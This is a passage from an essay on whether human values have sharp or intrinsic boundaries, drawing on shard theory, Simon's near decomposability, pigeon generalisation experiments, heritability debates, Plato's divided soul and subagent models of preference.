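# Are Human Values Separate Things? Boundaries Between Learned Values and Models of Value Formation

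## What would count as a sharp boundary between two values?

People usually describe what someone cares about as a list, such as honesty, friendship, and a good night's sleep. It is an open question whether human motivation is divided into such items or whether the person describing it makes the divisions. For example, a child might like apple juice, soda, and having a drink with her friends. She might have three values, or two (a taste for sweet drinks and a taste for company), or a dozen if apple juice at home and apple juice at her grandmother's count separately. Her everyday behavior doesn't settle how many she has, and it isn't obvious that there is a definite number.

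Psychologists and philosophers have long discussed what separates one value from another. In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want, the question took its present form in the debate over shard theory, an account of how rewards shape values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in September 2022. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, they take human values to be "shards", influences on decision-making that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. Pope pictures a continuum, although the word "shard" suggests hard edges.

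On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope gave two reasons for studying how human values form. The modest one is that anyone who wants a machine to respect human values should know what they are and how they change. The more ambitious one is that the best way to get a machine to share them may be to have it form values by the same underlying process. He compares a painter who copies a picture with a camera that photographs it. The camera reproduces every pixel more accurately, but the painter's copy also has brushwork and the smell of paint, which nobody thought to ask for. An engineer who plans to give a machine a written list of human values needs to know where one value ends and the next begins. Pope's approach requires less of a list, but the engineer still has to know whether the process produces separate values.

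### What a learned value is

From here on, a "learned value" means an influence on a person's decisions that was acquired through experience and favours some outcomes over others. The child's liking for soda is a learned value. Her blink reflex is not, because she never learned it, and nor is her knowledge that the soda is in the fridge, because it doesn't favour any outcome by itself.

This is close to Pope and Turner's own definition, and it is very broad. It counts a craving for donuts as a value, and also the urge to check a phone on the bedside table. The everyday meaning is much narrower. In the AXRP interview, Pope explains that people reserve the word for influences that others approve of and that they themselves endorse when they think about it. Most people want to go on being good people, whereas a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that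 improved her JavaScript until it was better than her Python.

Honesty may look like a distinct value partly because it has a name and people praise it. The broad definition ignores praise, so it removes this source of apparent boundaries, which helps when counting values. But it also leaves a very large number of small influences to sort.

Pope also thinks that values affect both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them. Someone who wonders how to get her mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, but not of an explosion that throws the body clear, even though that would also get her mother out. The child might think of soda first every time and still pick apple juice when she compares the two. A count of her values based on what occurs to her could then differ from one based on what she chooses.

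### How rewards build values

A *reward signal* is feedback that strengthens whatever came before it. Inborn circuits supply it in a brain, and the training programme supplies it as a score in a machine. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue more or less by accident. The sugar activates the circuits, and whatever the baby's brain was doing just beforehand becomes more likely to happen again.

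*Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. Udell supposes a crude rule that strengthens whatever was active in the last thirty seconds but not just before that. The rule is his guess at what the older parts of the brain could manage, and nobody measured it. It would strengthen the sight of a bright red disc and the reach towards it, along with any random kick of the leg. The kick does nothing to bring about the next lollipop, so it isn't consistently reinforced and stays weak.

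*Generalisation* is the spread of a learned response to situations that resemble the one in which the person learned it. In CHAI's example, a friend smiles, and the smile is rewarding. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. This effect generalises to later occasions, so the person is more inclined to spend time with the friend when he is around. In shard theory, the resulting set of context-triggered influences is a friendship shard. A *subshard* is one component of a shard, such as "if juice is in front of me, grab it".

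This could make the counting difficult. A child who drinks soda at a birthday party tastes sugar, holds a cup and laughs with her friends within the same thirty seconds. The next section covers how a shard for juice might grow out of such episodes, but we first need to establish what would make that shard *separate* from another.

### Blurred edges and drawn edges

People sometimes confuse whether a boundary is sharp with whether it is intrinsic. A boundary is *sharp* if it has no borderline cases, and blurred if it has some. It is *intrinsic* if the division exists in the motivational system however anyone describes it, and *conventional* if the describer draws it for convenience. Finding a borderline case between two values therefore doesn't show that the division between them is conventional.

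The border of Wyoming, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004), is sharp because a surveyor can say which side of it a fence post stands on, and conventional because it follows no break in the landscape. Mount Everest is a real feature of the terrain, whether or not anyone has named it, but nobody can say exactly where it ends. The edge of a black spot on white paper is at least roughly both sharp and intrinsic, and the boundary of a region like "the Midwest" is arguably neither.

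Philosophers disagree about why the boundary of Mount Everest seems unclear. Some hold that the mountain itself has no exact boundary. Others hold that there are many exact parcels of land and that people have never settled which one the name "Mount Everest" refers to. A third view is that the mountain has an exact boundary but we don't know where it is. The same three explanations are available for values, and all of them are compatible with people being unable to say whether helping a colleague move house was loyalty or friendship. Their motivation might be indeterminate, the two words might be imprecise, or they might not know enough about themselves to tell.

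A boundary can be conventional and still enclose something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gottlob Frege on the North Sea: we choose arbitrarily which part of the world's water to call by that name, but the sea is still objective. Similarly, if "liking sweet drinks" turns out to be a convenient bundle of likings, those likings still affect what the child reaches for.

A boundary can also be partly intrinsic and partly conventional. Even with the coastline of Britain, which looks like a clear case of a natural border, people end up setting part of the boundary themselves because its length and exact position are very hard to determine. Many divisions between values could be like this, and a yes-or-no notion of separateness would describe them poorly.

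### Separateness by degrees

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon offers a better tool, near decomposability, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Some hours later, the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

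The equations for this are the ordinary ones for heat flow. Assuming that all cubicles warm up equally easily, cubicle *i* changes at the rate

dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i),

where T is temperature and r_ij says how readily heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j*. The r's are large within a room and small across a room's wall. Simon picks a small number, ε, as a ceiling on the r's between rooms, and calls the system nearly decomposable if they all stay under it. Two results follow. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run a room does depend on the others, but only in aggregate: one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens.

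Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, with r = 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and r = 0.01 per hour between each cubicle and the one opposite it through the wall. A temperature difference within a room shrinks to about 37% of its size in half an hour, while a difference between the rooms takes 50 hours to shrink as much. If the wall is made thin enough to raise its r to 0.5 per hour, the two times become half an hour and one hour. There is then little point in talking about two rooms, though no particular wall thickness marks the change.

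Simon's idea applies well enough to values, though he was not writing about them. The cubicles correspond to small dispositions, such as reaching for juice on the table or asking for soda at a party. Heat flow corresponds to how far a change in one disposition alters another. A *partition*, a particular way of dividing a person's motivation into a list of values, then groups the dispositions into rooms.

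How strongly the dispositions affect one another is a fact about the child, but the describer chooses the cut-off, and the number of values may depend on that choice. How much it depends on the choice is also a fact about the child. In Simon's chemical example, the choice hardly matters. He puts typical covalent bonds, which hold atoms together within a molecule, at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds at about 10, so any cut-off between those levels divides a glass of water into the same parts, its molecules. A similar gap in the strengths of interaction among a person's dispositions would be good evidence of an intrinsic division. If the strengths varied smoothly from strong to weak, the describer's choice of cut-off would determine the number of values.

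Simon thought it "somewhat arbitrary" where one stops dividing a system. He also left open whether we can understand the world because it is built in layers of parts, or whether it only looks that way because we don't notice whatever isn't, though he thought the first was at least half the truth. Someone who finds a handful of tidy values in a person should likewise worry that they failed to notice whatever was less tidy.

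### Four tests

Evidence can bear on the boundary between two values in four ways, which can give different answers. For example, the values for soda and apple juice might change independently of each other but still run on mostly shared machinery. The question "how many values?" would then have no single answer, even though each narrower question would have one.

*Can one value change while the other stays fixed?* Suppose a bad can of soda makes the child sick. If she avoids soda for months but drinks apple juice as before, that is evidence for two values, whereas avoiding both would be evidence for one. Parts of a nearly decomposable system are independent only in the short run, so a result from the next morning may not hold a year later. Separate values can also shift together because of a shared cause. Simon made an exception for consumption in his picture of the economy because it has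 strong links to almost every other sector. Tiredness may play a similar role in a child. An exhausted child wants neither juice nor company, but that is little evidence that the two are the same value.

One test for a sharp boundary is whether each value has its own mechanism, meaning the circuit in a brain or set of units in an artificial neural network that produces its influence. A separate mechanism need not be in a separate place. Simon observes that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so a value's mechanism could spread across much of the brain and still work as a unit. Mechanisms can also share parts to different degrees. According to *Shard Theory*, circuits may share the parts that recognise things or have their own. Liking soda and liking apple juice could both rely on the same recognition of sweetness and have little else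 in common.

*Do intermediate cases exist?* Fizzy apple juice is an obvious one. An experimenter could offer the child a series of drinks that runs by small steps from still juice to soda. The drinks vary gradually by design, so the test is whether her response does too. Suppose she wants juice at breakfast and soda at parties. If she treats every drink up to some level of fizz as a breakfast drink and every drink beyond it as a party drink, the boundary is sharp. If her preference shifts a little with each step, it is blurred. Of the four tests, this one bears most directly on sharpness. A blurred result leaves open whether the division is intrinsic, because two things can be distinct without a line between them, as two mountain peaks joined by a saddle are.

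*Do different methods find the same division?* Researchers can ask the child what she likes, watch what she picks, or record her brain activity while she picks. If all three methods group soda with juice and put company by itself, it becomes hard to attribute the grouping to the person describing it. Agreement is much weaker evidence if every method started from the same list of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that we tend to call boundaries "natural" when they suit our interests, and researchers who all set out to measure "friendship" are likely to find it. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because the division may be conventional or one of the methods may be too coarse to detect it.

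## Does learning from reward draw edges between values?

Rewards could leave a child with a liking for juice that is separate from her other likes, or with a single broad liking that varies gradually, where "juice" names only part of the range. The outcome depends on what gets rewarded and how far the effect of each reward spreads. Pope and Turner's main worked example is a baby who comes to want juice. If their account produces edges between values anywhere, it should produce them in a case this simple.

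### How a juice shard grows

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that it learns most of its circuits from scratch, so genes may fix the large-scale layout, but the local wiring starts out mostly random. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and learns from its mistakes, which is how the baby gets a picture of the world. The third is that the brain learns from reward, through the credit assignment already described.

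The story starts when the baby, with a juice pouch in front of him, happens to get some juice into his mouth. The sugar sets off his reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the sip. After enough sips, he has a reflex to grab juice when he sees it within reach. The reflex is useless when the pouch is behind him, but sometimes he happens to turn around, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward then strengthens the turning as well.

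Meanwhile, his predictions improve. He comes to represent the pouch as a thing that stays put when he looks away, so he can think about juice he can't see. When he imagines crawling to the kitchen and finding juice there, the thought of juice activates some of the same tendencies as seeing it. This makes him more likely to carry out the plan, and if it works, the reward strengthens that way of planning too. Juice now influences his decisions even when there is none in the room.

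Pope and Turner call this story speculative. The critique *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares it with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. It finds the emphasis on context similar to conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the story suggests. For instance, a parent's remark that juice rots teeth might change the child's attitude to soda, cake and lollipops all at once, even though none of them was present.

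The juice shard contains a reflex, a habit of searching and a way of choosing plans. These work quite differently, but they count as one shard because they all came from the sugar reward that followed drinking juice. That shared origin is a fact about the baby's past, but it doesn't by itself give the shard an intrinsic boundary, because the definition groups influences that grew out of *similar* rewards, and similarity comes in degrees. Soda also sets off the sugar circuitry. Two people could agree about what happened to the baby and still disagree about whether there is one shard for sweet drinks or two, depending on how similar they think the rewards must be.

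Juice is also an unusually tidy case, because the reflex, the searching and the planning all tend to end with juice in the baby's mouth. In an appendix, Pope and Turner describe a "family shard" as an abstraction over varied subshards, which mostly don't steer towards the same kind of future. In an adult, these might lead to phoning a mother on her birthday, lending a brother money, or keeping quiet when an uncle talks politics. These influences might belong together if sorted by the rewards that produced them, but they favour different outcomes. So on Pope and Turner's account, "family" may be a convenient name for many small influences, each of which is real.

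### Rewards that arrive in a bundle

Udell argues in *Shard Theory* that values formed early in life should be continuous and should broaden with experience. One reason is the crude thirty-second rule for credit assignment. The other is that tasks never come one at a time. Getting a lollipop involves seeing it, reaching for it, and often persuading an adult first, and the mixture differs each time. Anything the baby can represent gains some strength if it tends to accompany the reward and helps a little in getting more of it. The range of such things widens as the baby receives more rewards.

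Small influences also link into chains. Udell's baby already reaches for bright red discs. One day he cries, which brings a lollipop close enough for him to start reaching. The reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The chain now responds to more situations than the reaching did alone. On this view, most shards are chains of this sort.

This is a good argument against expecting the baby's first hundred lollipops to give him a single clean value for sugar, but a weaker argument for a continuum. Blending joins things only as long as they keep occurring together. If the child in the earlier example drinks juice only at her grandmother's, her liking for juice, for the kitchen and for her grandmother will all grow from the same episodes. If she then has juice at nursery, on trains and at the neighbours', every drink will strengthen her liking for the taste, but only some will strengthen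 her liking for the kitchen. Varied surroundings can therefore separate values that a crude rule had joined, though they may not in every childhood.

Udell also admits that he has no good explanation for why people seem to get better at credit assignment as they get older. They may realise long afterwards which of their actions was the mistake, without any new punishment, and inborn reward circuitry shouldn't have access to that sort of understanding. He suggests that shards might influence which experiences the brain keeps practising its predictions on, but calls this underexplained. If credit assignment does become more precise with age, his argument for blended values applies best to small children and may hardly apply to a forty-year-old. He also thought that shard theory as a whole would probably not pan out.

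### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how the same kind of learning can produce one value or several. It is an invention for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Put the occasions on which the child might want a sweet drink on a line, so that similar occasions lie close together. Apple juice at breakfast is at 0, soda at a birthday party is at 4, and fizzy apple juice at a picnic is at 2. Suppose that every reward at a context *c* adds

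exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

to the strength of her response at context *x*. This is a bell curve, 1 at the context where the reward occurred and lower further away. The number *w* is the breadth of generalisation, and with w = 1 the expression is simply exp(−(x − c)²/2). A penalty subtracts the same amount that a reward would add.

| Experience | Breadth *w* | Response at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | Peaks |
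|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at 0 and 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 | two |
| Rewards at 0, 2 and 4 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.14 | one |
| Rewards at 0 and 4, penalty at 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.01 | −0.73 | 0.01 | 0.87 | two |
| Rewards at 0 and 4 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.14 | one |
| Rewards at 0, 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | three |

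If the child is rewarded only at breakfast and at the party, her interest peaks in those two situations and is low in between, so it would be natural to say that she values two things. After one rewarding picnic, the two peaks merge into one, highest at the picnic. If the fizzy juice at the picnic makes her sick instead, she develops an aversion between the two peaks, and they end up further apart than before. The learning rule is the same in each case.

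The last two rows keep the same experiences but change the breadth, *w*. When *w* doubles, the two original rewards produce one flat-topped hump. When it halves, three rewards that used to merge produce three peaks. Two equal bell curves merge into one peak when they are no more than 2*w* apart. The two original rewards are 4 apart, so a breadth of 2 is just enough to merge them.

The result also depends on the bell shape. If the effect of a reward instead falls off exponentially, as exp(−|x − c|), it has a sharp point at the rewarded context c, and two equal rewards always leave two peaks, however close they are. With rewards at 0 and 1, the response is 1.37 at each and 1.21 halfway between them. Whether neighbouring likings merge therefore depends partly on the exact form of generalisation, which experimenters can measure.

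The calculation leaves out a lot. A real child's occasions don't lie on a line, and the distances between them depend on how similar they seem to the child. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* gives the example of two notes an octave apart, which people hear as more alike than notes closer in frequency. When a child notices that parties and picnics both involve her friends, those contexts become closer for her without any new reward.

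### What pigeons do between two rewards

Experiments on generalisation go back to Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at sounds other than the one that had come before their food, and salivated more the more similar the sound was. Shepard (1987) recounts this history. In his view, there were no reliable methods for measuring the fall-off until Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish's work in the 1950s. They rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit in one colour, such as yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). Because the reward came only occasionally, the birds kept pecking long after it stopped, so Guttman and Kalish could show them other colours and count the pecks. The birds pecked most at the rewarded colour and progressively less at colours further from it on either side, with no sharp boundary between the colours they treated as rewarded and the rest.

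An experiment with two rewarded colours is closer to the case of the child with her juice and soda. Thomas (1963), in *A further study of stimulus generalization following three-stimulus discrimination training*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at 540 and 580 nm but not at 560 nm, halfway between. Control birds were trained with only the two rewarded colours. When tested without rewards on a range of colours, the control birds responded most at 540 and 580 nm, giving two peaks as in the first row of the table. If their generalisation around each rewarded colour followed equal bell curves, the curves' breadth must have been under 20 nm, because otherwise the peaks would have merged.

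The birds with the unrewarded colour in the middle pecked little near 560, and their curve was steeper there. Their peaks had also moved outwards, away from 560. The toy calculation moves the peaks outwards too, but only slightly, to about −0.2 and 4.2 with the penalty at 2. It doesn't reproduce the rise of the whole curve after the extra training, because a penalty in the calculation can only subtract. An unrewarded stretch apparently doesn't simply subtract from responding, at least when the animal gets nothing rather than getting sick.

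Psychologists call this outward movement *peak shift*. Harley Hanson gave the standard demonstration in 1959, which Gray (1970) describes in detail in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*. Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to a colour at 550 nm. He also showed each of four groups a second colour, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, without rewarding them for responding to it. He then tested them on 13 colours. Of the 24 birds, 21 responded most to a colour below 550 nm, away from the unrewarded one. Hanson had predicted that a closer unrewarded colour would shift the peak further and claimed that his results confirmed this, but Gray points out that the average peak was at 540 nm in all four groups.

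Kenneth Spence had explained such results in the 1930s by adding a curve of attraction to a curve of inhibition, as the toy calculation does. The thesis *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation* tested this using tones, with pigeons in an avoidance task. It computed the sum of the two separate curves and compared it with the responses of birds that had learned to tell tones apart. The sum had the right shape but shifted less than the birds' responses did. Addition seems to be a fair first approximation to how rewards and disappointments combine, but it probably understates how far a bad experience shifts neighbouring likings away from it.

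In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found much the same patterns in feeding, drinking and navigation, and with both light and sound. They conclude that bell curves describe the fall-off better than the exponentials often proposed. They also report that several rewarded stimuli close together produce one stretched bell curve. Both findings support the merging in the second row of the table, which an exponential fall-off would have prevented.

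Their review also covers changes in intensity, which the table leaves out. The bell shape holds when a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as a change of colour does. When a change makes the stimulus more intense, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli produce a considerably stronger response than any the animal knows. If sweetness works like this, a child who has only had mild apple juice may want something sweeter than anything she has tasted. Her experience would then have put no edge on the sweet side of her liking for juice.

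### Edges that depend on the training

Peak shift is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Gray tried to reproduce it using lines instead of colours. He rewarded 15 pigeons for pecking at a vertical line and gave them nothing for pecking at a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, depending on the group. None of the birds showed a shift. Three earlier attempts with tilted lines, by him or others, had also failed, although two published studies had succeeded. Gray suspected that other failures had gone unpublished.

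Even with colours, details of the training make a difference. Herbert Terrace introduced the unrewarded colour so gradually, at first for only two seconds at a time, that the birds hardly ever pecked at it, and their peaks didn't shift. In another of his experiments, reported by Gray, all four birds showed a shift after 30 sessions, two after 45, and only one after 60. So two birds rewarded in the same way at the same colours can end up with differently shaped preferences because one made mistakes during training, or because the experimenter stopped a month earlier. The toy calculation leaves out these effects because it takes into account only the positions of the rewards.

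Experience can also determine whether responses fall off at all. According to *Attention & Categorization*, Jenkins and Harrison rewarded one group of pigeons for pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone played and gave them nothing when the tone was 950 hertz. Another group heard only the 1,000-hertz tone while earning food. In tests with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, the first group's responses peaked around the rewarded tone, while the second group pecked equally during all of them. The second group's value for pecking covered the whole range of tones because their food had never depended on pitch.

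Guttman and Kalish's birds hadn't learned to tell colours apart in the laboratory either, yet their responses fell off smoothly. They may have learned to do so before they arrived. Riley and Leuin tested this by raising birds in light of a single wavelength (589 nm) and training them to peck at a disc of that colour. The birds still preferred a disc at 569 nm to one at 550 nm. Others who raised birds with a single sound got flat responses again. Peterson's ducklings, also raised in 589 nm light, gave fairly flat responses to a wider range of colours, so the evidence for colour is mixed. Honig and Urcuioli, who reviewed the first 25 years of research after Guttman and Kalish, describe the literature on early rearing as limited. It does suggest that animals are born with a graded sense of similarity for some features and have to learn it for others.

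More practice narrows the curve. Hearst and Koresko rewarded four groups of pigeons for pecking at a vertical line, for 2, 4, 7 or 14 sessions of 50 minutes, and then showed them nine orientations. The birds pecked only about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one after two sessions, but more than three times as much after 14. The curve broadens as the delay between training and test grows, possibly because the birds forget exactly what the rewarded stimulus looked like. In the toy calculation, *w* falls with training and rises with time since training, so the number of peaks can change without any new kind of reward. A child's tastes for juice and soda might form two peaks during a summer of daily drinks and merge by the following spring.

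All this evidence concerns only one of the four tests from the previous section, the one about intermediate cases. It reveals very little about whether two peaks have separate mechanisms. The pigeons at 540 and 580 nm were working for the same grain, so two peaks in their responses don't show that they had two ultimate ends. A gradient may also reflect poor eyesight or memory as much as motivation, because a bird that can't tell 550 from 552 nm will treat them alike whatever it wants. The experiments do show that reward by itself tends to produce gradual slopes, and that steep drops appear where a difference between stimuli has affected reward in the animal's experience.

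### Sudden switches on a smooth slope

People's choices often look more clear-cut than these curves. The child either asks for a drink or doesn't, but a smooth tendency can produce this abrupt switch if she asks only when the strength of her response is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 in the first row of the table, she asks from 0 to about 1.2 and from 2.8 to 4, but not in between. An observer would see two sharply bounded likings. If she is thirsty and the threshold drops to 0.25, she asks along the whole line, because the lowest point of the valley is 0.27. The observer would now see a single liking, though what she has learned is the same.

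Competition between two actions has the same effect. Suppose the reward at 0 strengthens only reaching for juice, the reward at 4 strengthens only reaching for soda, and the stronger tendency wins. At 1.9, the tendency is 0.16 for juice and 0.11 for soda, so she takes the juice. At 2.1 the numbers are reversed, and she takes the soda. Her behavior flips at about 2, even though she has little preference either way there.

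Animals do something like this. When experimenters teach them one response to one stimulus and a different response to another, the range of stimuli divides into two classes with a region of transition between them. Within a class, every stimulus produces about the same mix of the two responses, at the same rate, without the usual fall-off. But the time before the first response still varies along the range, in a curve with peaks at the two training stimuli, which shows a graded tendency that the animals' choices don't reveal.

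This complicates the test with the series of ever fizzier drinks. An abrupt switch partway along the series shows that the child's choices have a sharp boundary, but her underlying liking may not. Recording how long she hesitates, as well as what she picks, would help. If she chose slowly and reluctantly near the switch but quickly far from it, that would suggest that her liking changes gradually and a threshold turns it into a choice. That threshold can still be a real feature of the child rather than just a convention. But if it moves whenever she is thirsty or tired, it is a poor candidate for a boundary between two values.

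### Would inborn values have sharper edges?

The explanations so far have relied only on reward and experience, as shard theory mostly does. In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this approach is wrong about humans. He considers shard theory a modern version of the blank slate, the idea that people acquire nearly everything in their minds after birth, starting with only a few inborn sources of pleasure and pain. His evidence is *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a trait that goes along with differences in their genes, measured from 0 to 1.

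Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications on twins, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and lists studies that found some genetic influence on food preferences, religiosity, moral intuitions and attitudes to dishonesty. He also says the heritability of behavioral traits tends to rise as people grow up. He would expect heritability to fall if genes only set up simple reward circuits before birth and experience determined the rest.

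Turner had already answered much the same objection from a reader of the original essay. Mathematical ability is heritable too, he said, but it probably isn't hard-coded, since our ancestors had no use for most of mathematics. Genes might instead influence how well learning works in the parts of the brain that usually end up doing mathematics, or how the neurons there are first connected. He expects something similar to explain why biases are heritable.

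The reply is sound, within limits. Heritability describes differences within a population, not the mechanism behind them, so a heritable trait needn't have a genetically specified circuit of its own. Learning from reward may even explain why heritability rises with age, since a child with a slight inborn liking for company will seek it out, be rewarded for it, and become more sociable than she was likely to seem at three. But if genes can adjust the learning process in enough ways to produce a heritable leaning towards religion or conservatism, shard theory no longer predicts much about which values a given set of experiences will produce. I read Miller's figures as showing how much of the theory remains unspecified, not as refuting it.

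The two sides disagree less about edges than they seem to. In the earlier example, rewards at 0, 2 and 4 produced a single hump. If a second child inherited circuitry that responds only half as strongly to the fizzy juice at 2, the same experiences would give her two peaks of about 1.08 with a dip to 0.77 between them. An inherited difference in *w* would do the same. So inborn differences can change how many peaks a person has even if no gene codes for any of the peaks, and the slopes remain as gradual as before.

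Inborn reactions aren't usually sharply bounded either. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that animals generalise in largely the same way whether they learned a reaction or inherited it. Separate inborn reward channels, say one for sugar and one for company, would be a stronger case for intrinsic edges. Whether the brain has such channels is a question for neuroscience, because evidence of heritability can't show it.

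Genetic studies could still help by measuring how far the genes behind two values overlap, since many genes influence each trait and each gene influences many traits. Some of Miller's own examples concern this kind of overlap. Fussiness about food and fear of new foods have different names, but in children they largely share their genetic causes. Preferences for meat involve different genes in men and in women, even though we use one name for them. If a taste for sweet drinks and a taste for company shared few genes, that would be better evidence that the two are separate than a high heritability for either.

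## Are values separate parts, a continuum or one overall judgement?

Two people could agree about every reward the child has ever had and still disagree about how her motivation is organized. One might think she has separate values, such as one for sweet drinks and another for company. The other might think she has a continuum of slightly different likings with no natural boundaries between them. Her brain might also give each idea a single overall score, and she might act on the ideas that score well. Her "values" would then only be things that raise or lower the score.

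### The thirsty man who refuses to drink

The oldest argument for separate parts is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates considers people who are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. A modern example would be a patient who longs for water an hour before an operation but refuses it. Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing can't do opposite things in the same respect, towards the same object, at the same time. Longing and refusing are opposites, and the patient does both at once, so something in him urges him to drink and something else holds him back. Socrates identifies these with appetite and reason, and later adds a third part, spirit, to account for anger.

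Much depends on the words "in the same respect". Socrates discusses a spinning top that stays on one spot, which is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its rim. Likewise, the patient might want the water because it's cold and wet, and refuse it because drinking before an anaesthetic is dangerous. His attitudes would then be opposite in different respects, and the principle wouldn't require us to divide his mind. Socrates tries to block this reply by arguing that thirst is a desire only for drink, so it can't take account of the operation. That seems right, but it only shows that the refusal and the thirst have different sources, and one calculation can take both into account. A woman viewing a flat may be torn because she likes the short walk to work and dislikes the traffic noise, but we wouldn't conclude that two separate agents inside her are judging the flat.

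The argument also implies too many parts. Suppose the child likes soda because it's sweet and dislikes it because the bubbles sting her nose. Both attitudes belong to appetite, and both are about the same drink. By Socrates' reasoning, appetite would have two parts, and more for everything else she both likes and dislikes.

It is hard to explain as an ordinary weighing-up why the losing side often persists. The patient is still thirsty after he decides not to drink, whereas the traffic noise stops mattering once the woman has turned the flat down. His thirst persists because a shortage of water in his body keeps producing it, whatever he decides. That is good evidence that thirst is a separate drive. Persistence is weaker evidence about learned values, because a broken promise can also keep bothering someone, even though no one has found a comparable bodily source for that feeling.

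IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* also asks whether inner conflict shows that a person is more than one agent, which it says is hard to answer without a theory of the self. If selves emerge from mental processes, two lasting sets of wants and beliefs could perhaps be two selves. If a self is instead what makes those processes possible, the same conflict could occur within one self. Someone who argues that values are separate parts therefore needs evidence beyond conflict, such as signs that the parts know different things or learn separately.

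### Committees in the head

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a society of a great many "agents", each too simple to have a mind of its own. When a child plays with blocks, an agent called Builder stacks them, another called Wrecker knocks the tower down, and both work under a larger agent for playing. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, the agent for playing loses influence and another, such as one for eating, takes over. Conflict can arise at any level, so Minsky could divide appetite over the soda and its bubbles. The drawback is that the number of parts depends on the level at which someone chooses to count.

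Other models treat parts of the mind as *subagents* that have their own goals and make their own plans. Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on these models, holds that different situations activate different subagents, so a person's view of which outcome is better can change with which features of the decision stand out.

This resembles shard theory, but Pope and Turner state that shards are not discrete subagents with their own world models. When the baby's juice shard is active, it "bids" for juice, meaning that it raises the probability of plans that lead to juice in ways that have worked before. The shard doesn't make the plans itself, and it uses the same world model as every other shard. Pope and Turner didn't want readers to imagine little people in the head. In reply to a reader, they guessed that even the most sophisticated shards have no private world model, but said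 they had little evidence about such shards.

Sotala objected that therapists who work with a client's "parts" seem to find parts with beliefs of their own. He also drew on a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy that people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar by retrieving memories of how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. In their account, the memories have to take turns because only a few pathways connect them to the decision. Sotala suggests that each network of memories is a miniature world model. For example, a baby's network for juice would cover what happens when he licks the juice, but not what happens when adults expect him to say thank you.

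If so, shards do have small world models. Part of this disagreement is about how much something must represent before it counts as a world model. The rest is testable. If a shard had its own private world model, some of what the child learns while looking for juice would not help her when she looks for her friends.

### What refused trades reveal

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, tried to derive subagents from choices alone. His essay *Why Subagents?* starts from an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Giving each topping a score can't explain both refusals. If pepperoni scored higher, the agent would give up mushroom for it, and if the two scored the same, a small bribe would get it to swap either way. The agent's preferences are *incomplete*, because it neither ranks one topping above the other nor treats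 them as equal. It would refuse both swaps if it were a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both must consent to a swap.

However, we can't tell from the refusals which members the committee has. Suppose the restaurant adds olives, and the man refuses all six possible swaps. The committee could have three members who each care only about a different topping. It could also have two members, one ranking the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, olive and the other ranking them in the opposite order, because every swap would then make one of them worse off. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that many sets of subagents can express the same preferences, and asks what the smallest sufficient number would be. Other readers note that the refusals are explained mostly by the unanimity rule, and that someone might refuse to swap because he lacks the information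 or time to compare the options.

Wentworth has also withdrawn part of the argument. He had claimed that nothing was inherently wrong with such preferences, but four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he accepted that they imply a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy would have served the agent better by its own standards.

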